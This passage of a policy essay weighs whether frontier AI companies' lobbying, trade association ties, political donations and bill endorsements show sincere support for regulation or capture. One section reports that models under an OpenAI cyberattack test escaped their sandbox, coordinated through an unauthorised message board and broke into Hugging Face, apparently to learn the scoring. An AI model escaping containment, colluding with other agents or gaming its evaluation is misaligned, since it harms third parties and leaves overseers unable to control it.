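Perrigo wrote that OpenAI had lobbied for weaker rules "even as" it called in public for stronger ones. But OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, and before it released ChatGPT. None of the private meetings in the article took place in the weeks when Altman was calling for regulation. OpenAI may have come to take the risks more seriously in those months, as it hinted in its reply. The two positions can also be consistent, since a company can want strict rules for future models and light ones for its current products. Altman told senators that the license he proposed would not apply to any model OpenAI was then selling,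 whereas the EU's label would have applied to GPT-3.

OpenAI did not offer that explanation, and the documents support part of the charge. A Commission source said that at the June 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI asked for exemptions from the draft law, then proposed licensing eight months later at a hearing where there was no bill to discuss.

### Trade associations

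Membership of a trade association is much weaker evidence, but there is far more of it. Committee staff of the California State Assembly recorded that the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed SB 1047. In March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) told a Senate committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". On the day the Assembly passed the bill, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter with NetChoice and six other organisations. Two days later, two more associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), wrote to Newsom to warn of "perpetually uncertain liability".

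Trade associations also call for regulation in general terms. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical" before arguing that this bill had "missed the mark entirely".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance later opposed New York's RAISE Act.

| Association | Frontier companies among its members | Frontier bills it opposed |
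|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | SB 1047; SB 53 unless amended |
| CCIA | Google, Meta | SB 1047; SB 53 unless amended; RAISE Act |
| Chamber of Progress | Google | SB 1047; SB 53 |
| NetChoice | Google, Meta | SB 1047 |
| Tech:NYC | Google, Meta | RAISE Act |
| AI Alliance | Meta | RAISE Act |

OpenAI and Google also opposed SB 1047 in their own names, so critics can show the companies' opposition without TechNet's letter. Google and Meta filed nothing on SB 53, so association letters matter more there as evidence of their positions. The case for attributing TechNet's letters to a member company is stronger for Google because its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, sits on TechNet's executive council. He can probably influence the association's letters, though his seat doesn't show that he influenced any particular one.

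OpenAI and Anthropic were newer members. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists OpenAI's arrival, then Anthropic's, then that of a group including the AI company Cohere. Axios (2024) reported the group's arrival on 1 October 2024, so OpenAI and Anthropic had joined by then, about a month after SB 1047 passed. Either could have joined after TechNet first opposed the bill. Axios also noted that companies want groups like TechNet partly "to fight off any bills they don't want". If so, a company that joins expects its dues to pay for some opposition, even if it does not choose which bills to oppose.

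Anthropic is the clearest case of a company publicly disagreeing with its trade association. It supported SB 53, while California State Assembly committee staff listed TechNet, of which it is a member, as "oppose unless amended". TechNet members can evidently disagree with it in public on a major bill, so the silence of other members is slightly stronger evidence that they accepted its position.

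Companies can also endorse a bill alongside a trade association. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names Meta and Microsoft as well as TechNet and NetChoice. The list covers Cruz's SANDBOX Act, under which AI companies could apply for waivers from federal rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and TechNet's support does not mean that they support the bill.

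In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. Trade associations and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. The gap between associations and businesses was largest for legal sources, which associations cited at more than three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave legal and governmental evidence to their associations.

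This fits the view that an association's filings are part of its members' case. But the researchers did not separate frontier companies from other businesses, and they counted sources rather than positions. They also found little support for the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

An association may also sound more alarmed than its members are. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) draws on 857 submissions to the European Commission's consultations on AI rules in 2020 and 2021. It suggests that business associations may amplify their concerns in public when they are unsure whether private lobbying is working. A strongly worded letter from TechNet could therefore overstate Google's own concerns.

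### Leading the Future and OpenAI

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that favours light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the network launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

Its main committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to the federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, together a third of the total.

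OpenAI denies that this money reflects its views. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations". It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

The filings support OpenAI's account of the donations, but OpenAI and Leading the Future were closer than the post suggests. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied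 that OpenAI had never funded it or any of its affiliates and that its two leaders made every decision. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane had advised at the start but was no longer involved.

Leamer was in a position to know who funded his group, but he may have said "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money could have reached the group through Leading the Future. Outsiders cannot check this because a nonprofit of this kind does not have to name its donors.

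The network's positions are also ambiguous evidence of OpenAI's influence. In spring 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed the stricter SB 315 before the governor signed it. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, once the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The shift towards OpenAI's position could reflect the company's influence, but a political group also has reason to stop fighting bills that have already passed.

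The donations are good evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2025 and weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted. They are still better evidence of OpenAI's views than an ordinary employee's gift would be, because Brockman helps run the company and its head of policy helped the network start. But they do not make OpenAI responsible for each of the network's adverts, especially when two other donors gave twice as much. Brockman's giving was unusual within the company. Gizmodo found that Altman's largest political contribution in 2025 was $7,000.

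OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the network at a meeting in May, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits them with changing Brockman's mind about donating more. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

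### Payments by Meta and Anthropic

The Brennan Center reports that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars of company money to each of its two political committees, one for California and one for state candidates across the country. Its payments are therefore easier to attribute to the company than Brockman's are to OpenAI.

Anthropic also spent its own money, but in favour of regulation. It gave Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group's priorities include making AI companies more transparent and opposing preemption without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The nonprofit has ties to two super PACs, one for each party.

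Some coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the first gift as money for candidates. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

The restriction may not reduce spending on elections. Suppose a group has $20 million that it can spend on anything and plans to put half into policy work and half into elections. If a donor gives it $10 million for policy work only, the group can spend its whole $20 million on elections and do just as much policy work as before. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift could have freed other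 money in this way. Whether it did depends on what the group would have spent on policy without the gift.

Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). If Brockman's donation counts as personal, so does Amodei's. The $40 million, however, came from Anthropic itself. It is evidence against the charge because Anthropic was paying to promote binding rules that would apply to itself, though it also gains influence over those rules.

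### Alex Bores and the midterms

The two networks opposed each other most directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, the state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a lower total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

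Both sides can misread this outcome. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so his victory was hardly a vote against regulation, and the side that spent less got the result it wanted. Leading the Future's endorsement of the RAISE Act is more revealing, because the network had spent millions opposing Bores, one of the law's authors. The final act was weaker than the bill Bores had first passed, so the network could say it had objected to the earlier version. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next bill may remember the adverts against Bores better than the endorsement.

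By the general election in November, the industry's network had become more cautious, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In its biggest competitive race, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

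Supporters of regulation spent more than its opponents over the whole campaign. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that, as of 6 November, super PACs that favour AI safety or are hostile to the industry had spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from the Leading the Future side. Critics who cite AI money in the midterms as proof that the industry buys its way out of regulation leave out the larger share. But these totals combine very different donors, so they are weak evidence about any one company.

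### What disclosure rules reveal and hide

The public knows what the Brockmans gave because super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action do not have to name theirs, and Anthropic's gifts are public only because Anthropic announced them. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that passing money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures where it came from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes reporting by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million of its spending through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

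In Washington, companies report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. If one company lobbied for the FRONTIER Act's audits and another lobbied to remove them, both could write "H.R. 9925" on the form, and a reader could not tell their positions apart. Similarly, Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had a registered lobbyist working on SB 1047, but readers could not tell from that what the lobbyist wanted until OpenAI published its letter.

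Some states require more disclosure, such as Colorado, which makes lobbyists report whether they support or oppose a bill. Even that would not reveal that a company supporting a bill in public had privately asked a senator to remove its penalties. Evidence of such requests usually comes from leaks, or from freedom of information laws like the one TIME used to obtain OpenAI's white paper. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so a reporter cannot use it to demand the papers a company sends to a senator. The lack of any known contradictory requests in Washington is therefore weak evidence that a company's private lobbying matches its public position, for Anthropic as much as for OpenAI or Google.

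## What endorsements show about motive

Outsiders rarely see what companies ask for in private, so they try to infer motives from what companies support in public. Such inferences are not safe without knowing what the company gave up by endorsing the bill. Musk's support for SB 1047 looks like proof that he meant his warnings about AI. When OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills in 2026, Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* treated their approval as a reason to question the bills.

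### Cheap talk and costly signals

Legislators learn little from a company's praise of regulation, because a company that dislikes regulation can praise it as warmly as one that wants it. Statements that don't commit the speaker to anything can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where he is going.

A costly signal is informative because only some speakers would find it worth sending. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). If a degree is much harder work for weak students than for strong ones, employers can learn something about a graduate's ability from it, even if the course taught nothing useful. They would learn nothing from it if everyone could get the degree with equal ease.

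An endorsement of a bill can be either kind of statement, depending largely on when the company makes it. Suppose a bill would cost a company $10 million if it became law, and endorsing it would earn the company goodwill worth $1 million. The company does not care about safety. On average, the endorsement costs it

*rise in the bill's chance of becoming law × cost of the law to the company*

Early in the session, a large company's endorsement might raise the bill's chance of becoming law from 40 to 60 percent. The expected cost to the company is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million, so it keeps quiet. After both houses have passed the bill and the governor is nearly certain to sign, the same endorsement might raise the chance from 98 to 99 percent. The expected cost is now $100,000, and the company endorses. A company that wanted the law for its own sake might have endorsed at either point, so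 only an early endorsement helps legislators tell the two companies apart.

### Capture and rivals' costs

Even an early endorsement is weaker evidence of concern for safety if the bill would hurt a competitor more. Suppose the law costs the company $10 million and its main rival $30 million. That difference alone gives the company no reason to want the law, but the rival may have to raise prices or delay a product. If customers worth $15 million in profit then switch to the company, it comes out $5 million ahead and has a reason to endorse the bill even if it doesn't care about safety. If the customers who switch are worth only $4 million, the company loses $6 million and would need some other reason to endorse the bill.

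Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. It works best when compliance costs large and small companies about the same amount. A safety programme costing $30 million a year would take 0.15 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year and 5 percent for one that earns $600 million.

The best-known example is Philip Morris's support for a 2009 act of Congress that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris made Marlboro, the market leader. Its largest competitors opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it harder to win Marlboro's customers. The law may well have improved public health too, and Philip Morris's motives do not show whether it did.

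Raising rivals' costs is one form of regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who includes any process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 were capture even if every one of them improved the bill. The narrower definition is more useful here because it requires evidence that the public lost something.

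The same article gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and officials' dependence on those companies for technical knowledge. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, add that the most capable models are very expensive to train and cheap to run, which favours a few large producers, and that such concentration may lead to more capture. One benefit they point out is that a producer with fewer close competitors may feel less pressure to release a model early and neglect safety research.

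The most direct study of capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like, which companies had influence and how they used it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people.

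The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Capture therefore does not always lead companies to support strict rules. Capture that produces weak rules is close to what the companies are accused of. But a company that uses capture to raise its rivals' costs should do the opposite and welcome a strict bill that hurts them more.

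The study's seventeen interviews show what informed people suspected in the early years of the debate, but they cannot show how common any practice was. The counts record how many experts mentioned each channel of influence, not how well it worked. The researchers did not check the experts' impressions against companies' internal documents or the outcomes of particular bills.

### Musk's endorsement of SB 1047

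On 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote, Musk wrote on X that SB 1047 was a "tough call" and that his view would upset some people, but that California should "probably pass" the bill. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* also quotes his explanation that he had advocated AI regulation "for over 20 years", as he would for any technology that might endanger the public.

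The bill would have applied to xAI. That summer the company began training models at a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and outside estimates put the computation used to train its next major model, Grok 3, at several times the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Renting that many chips for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost $480 million. Based on that rough figure, the maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat would have been $48 million (10%) for a first violation and $144 million (30%) for any later one.

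The routine duties would probably have been a bigger change for xAI than for its main competitors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published theirs, but xAI had not. xAI therefore looks more like the company in the earlier example that pays $30 million than the one that pays $10 million.

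That counts against the idea that Musk wanted to burden his rivals, but rivalry could have influenced him in other ways. He had helped to found OpenAI, and he had sued it again three weeks before his post. OpenAI had come out against the bill on 21 August, so supporting it let Musk appear more responsible than Altman. He had also called for restraint while building a competitor before. In March 2023 he set up xAI and signed the letter asking other laboratories to pause.

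Musk's endorsement carried some risk, although a third reading is that he had little to lose. He only had to write a short post, which he hedged with "probably", and did not have to send the legislature a letter or pay a lobbyist. But the bill's passage was in doubt, and support from a famous person who would have to obey it could have helped it pass. Andreessen Horowitz, which was fighting the bill, had invested in xAI three months earlier.

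Long-held concern explains the post best. Musk's claim of 20 years is hard to confirm, but he had said publicly by 2014 that AI might need regulatory oversight, before OpenAI existed and long before he had an AI company to protect. The 2024 endorsement fits that record and went against his company's likely interest in avoiding penalties and paperwork. Rivalry may have made the endorsement more enjoyable, but nothing in the public record shows that it was the reason.

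### xAI's later conduct

Critics sometimes contrast this endorsement with xAI's lawsuits. On 29 December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, on trade-secret and free-speech grounds. The law took effect three days later, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to block it while the case continued. The next month xAI sued Colorado, partly on free-speech grounds, over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

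These lawsuits don't contradict Musk's support for SB 1047, which was about catastrophes, not training data or hiring. In his post, he also endorsed the broader principle that governments should regulate AI like any other product that might endanger the public. The suits conflict with that principle if a biased hiring system is such a danger, but Musk evidently doesn't think it is.

xAI drew the same line in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach and complained that other parts of the AI Act and the code would harm innovation. It still has to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but must show in another way that it does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and Meta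 signed none of it. The safety chapter is the most demanding one for a frontier developer, so a company that only wanted to avoid work would have chosen differently.

Whether a company keeps its own promises is a harder test of motive than whether its leader endorses a bill. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 but missed its own deadline for the final version, which appeared in August. It released Grok 4 in July without the kind of safety report competitors usually publish with a new model, and added one weeks later. It also took no registered position on SB 53, a much lighter bill than the one Musk had supported. Musk may sincerely have wanted a law requiring every laboratory, including his own, to take precautions, while running a laboratory that delayed them until it had to act.

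Musk's endorsement refutes the claim that every frontier company opposed SB 1047. It is much weaker evidence against a charge about how these companies usually behave. A legislator could not learn from Musk's post how OpenAI, Google or Meta would treat the next bill, because those companies did not share his reasons or his history. Critics would be more accurate if they named the companies that opposed the bill instead of writing that "the industry" did.

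### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

Musk supported one bill that might have cost him money, while OpenAI supported a series of bills within a few months in 2026, and the cost of supporting them varied greatly.

A year earlier, OpenAI was still trying to restrain the states. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, recalls a 2025 post in which Lehane wrote favourably of the aims behind a federal moratorium on state laws. He also asked Newsom to accept other frameworks in place of California's. OpenAI opposed SB 53 mostly in private. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a reposted news report, states that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against it. Both can be right, since a company can lobby against a bill without opposing it publicly.

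In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and it would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology.

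Anthropic opposed the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass because it took such a weak approach to corporate responsibility for a catastrophe. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer report in which Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

OpenAI retreated in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for the bill, told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and had been "silent" on the shield, which some people took for approval. This explanation is hard to accept because the bill offered the shield in return for publishing a safety plan, and press coverage had treated the shield as the main point. A company that supports a bill without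 reservation usually supports its central provision. If OpenAI objected to the shield in April, it could have said so in its testimony.

But in the same week OpenAI took a greater risk by joining Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which would require annual outside audits. The Illinois legislature had not yet passed the bill, and much of the technology industry was lobbying against it, so OpenAI's support could have affected the result. That makes the endorsement better evidence of a change in the company's position than most of what it did later.

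### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, a closed environment without access to outside computers. Two of them escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The evaluation group METR (2026) gives more detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The models were running as many separate agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

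OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. Legislators wrote the law mainly to address deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report that its model stole another company's confidential data during a test.

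On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to close this gap, requesting that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security rules for the whole process of building a model.

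The proposed monitoring duty was narrow. It would not have covered an agent that broke into its own developer's computers, because no third party would have been compromised, though the security rules might have covered that case. The request also came late in the legislative session, which ended on 31 August. California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so lawmakers had about a week to draft the changes and agree on them. OpenAI risked little by making a request that was so unlikely to become law that year, although legislators can hold the company to it in later sessions.

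### The four California bills

In a 9 September post, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four more bills and noted that all four had passed the legislature. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before, which would have made the endorsement worthless as evidence of motive.

That date is wrong. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) both report that Newsom signed the two bills on Wednesday 9 September, and Gizmodo adds that OpenAI made its announcement in the hours before. The corrected date is only slightly better for OpenAI, because Newsom had almost certainly decided to sign before the announcement. Anthropic had endorsed both bills in August, while the legislature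 was still in session.

| Bill | What it requires | Who bears most of the cost | OpenAI's public support | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A state process for designating independent organisations that assess AI | The state and the organisations that apply | 9 September, after passage | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | Auditors | 9 September, after passage | 9 September |
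| SB 1119 | Protections for children who use chatbots, with liability | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | 28 August, before passage | 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Screening by companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it | Those companies | 9 September, after passage | 30 September |

OpenAI would have given up little by endorsing three of the four bills, even months earlier. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, who must register from 2029. AB 1864, which Newsom approved three weeks later according to GovBuddy, places its screening duties on gene-synthesis businesses.

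OpenAI did depart somewhat from its allies' position. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association of which OpenAI was a member in 2024, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405. It argued that California would add to fragmentation by creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state laws a year before.

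SB 1119 is the exception. Its supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him. The law requires age verification, parental controls, crisis support and limits on advertising to children. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including output that encourages self-harm or isolates users from friends and family through emotional manipulation.

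OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it strongly supported the bill. The legislature passed it on the night of 31 August. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the vote as overwhelming and bipartisan. The letter probably made no difference to that vote, but it might have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots the previous October.

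Forlini reports that OpenAI negotiated intensely with the bill's three authors, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Her source could not reveal which points caused the most trouble. OpenAI may have persuaded the legislators to remove provisions that would have burdened it more, so its support for the final version doesn't show that it would have supported the earlier ones.

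### Explanations for the change

In the September post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI was now endorsing some bills it had not endorsed in the past "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". Capabilities had in fact jumped. Less than a month after the break-in, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. Lehane also wrote that AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days.

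This explains the support for auditors and DNA screening fairly well, since outside checks and barriers to biological weapons matter more when models are more capable. It explains the support for SB 1119 poorly, because chatbots less capable than Astra could already flatter a lonely teenager, and the death that inspired the law happened in 2025.

The break-in is a good explanation for the August request, which described almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had done. After its own models attacked a stranger's computers, OpenAI knew more about the risk and also had a reputation to repair. Either concern would have led to the same request. But the break-in can't explain why OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, two months before it happened. The company was already moving towards supporting stricter state laws by then, probably in part because SB 3444 had met a hostile reaction and had poor prospects.

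Lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to look responsible, above all on children's safety. Opposing a law named after a boy whose family was suing the company would have badly damaged its public image. The liability in SB 1119 may also have added less to OpenAI's legal exposure than it seems, because plaintiffs were already trying to persuade courts that the company owed its users reasonable care. OpenAI's new positions earned it little leniency, if that was what it hoped for. California sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

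OpenAI's reported plans to sell shares to the public are less helpful in explaining why it supported these bills, because a share offering could also have led it to oppose them. Investors may prefer a company that gets on with regulators and faces clear rules, but they may equally dislike new costs and new grounds for lawsuits.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wanted in SB 53 could create a regulatory "moat". Newer companies would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews that OpenAI could more easily afford. The Next Web similarly observed that a well-resourced frontier laboratory already did everything OpenAI proposed in September.

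One weakness of the moat argument, which Kimura's wording allows for, is that it depends on the requirements eventually applying to more companies. SB 53 places its main duties only on large developers, and OpenAI did not ask California to lower the revenue threshold. In September Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out start-ups and small developers. A company trying to crush small competitors would not ask for them to be exempt. The rivals that might suffer are those above the threshold with less developed safety programmes, a description that fits xAI better than any start-up.

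OpenAI had already paid for many of the safeguards it wanted the law to require. It said they had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That expense is poor evidence of what a new law would cost OpenAI, because the company would have borne it anyway. But the law would take away its freedom to stop. Under a voluntary policy, OpenAI could cut back its monitoring to save computing power if a competitor pulled ahead, which a statute would prevent. A company that cares about safety might want to bind itself in this way, provided its competitors are bound too, but so might a company that has no intention of cutting back and would like its competitors to pay for the same safeguards.

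### When capture and sincerity predict the same thing

Kimura thought that OpenAI's proposals could give it an advantage and that advanced models might still need the protections. "Both of those statements can exist at the same time," he said. An executive can likewise believe that unmonitored agents are dangerous and be pleased that a rival will find monitoring expensive. Legislators can ask whether a rule would protect the public without working out how much each motive matters, and they can set thresholds or fees so that the rule does not shut out companies that pose little risk.

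The distinction still matters in judging the charge, because critics can too easily treat opposition to a strict bill as proof of the charge and support for one as proof of regulatory capture. No company could then do anything to its credit. A fair critic has to say in advance what would count in a company's favour. One reasonable standard is whether the company supported a rule early, while the outcome was in doubt, even though the rule would cost it more than its competitors.

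SB 315 meets that standard on timing, but its audits would burden Anthropic and Google as well. SB 1119 comes closer to meeting it on cost. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18, whereas OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT made for teenagers. OpenAI therefore backed a law that would bind it and spare its closest rival. The law would also burden Google and Meta, which have young users too. But a company whose main aim was to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to start with a bill that spared Anthropic.
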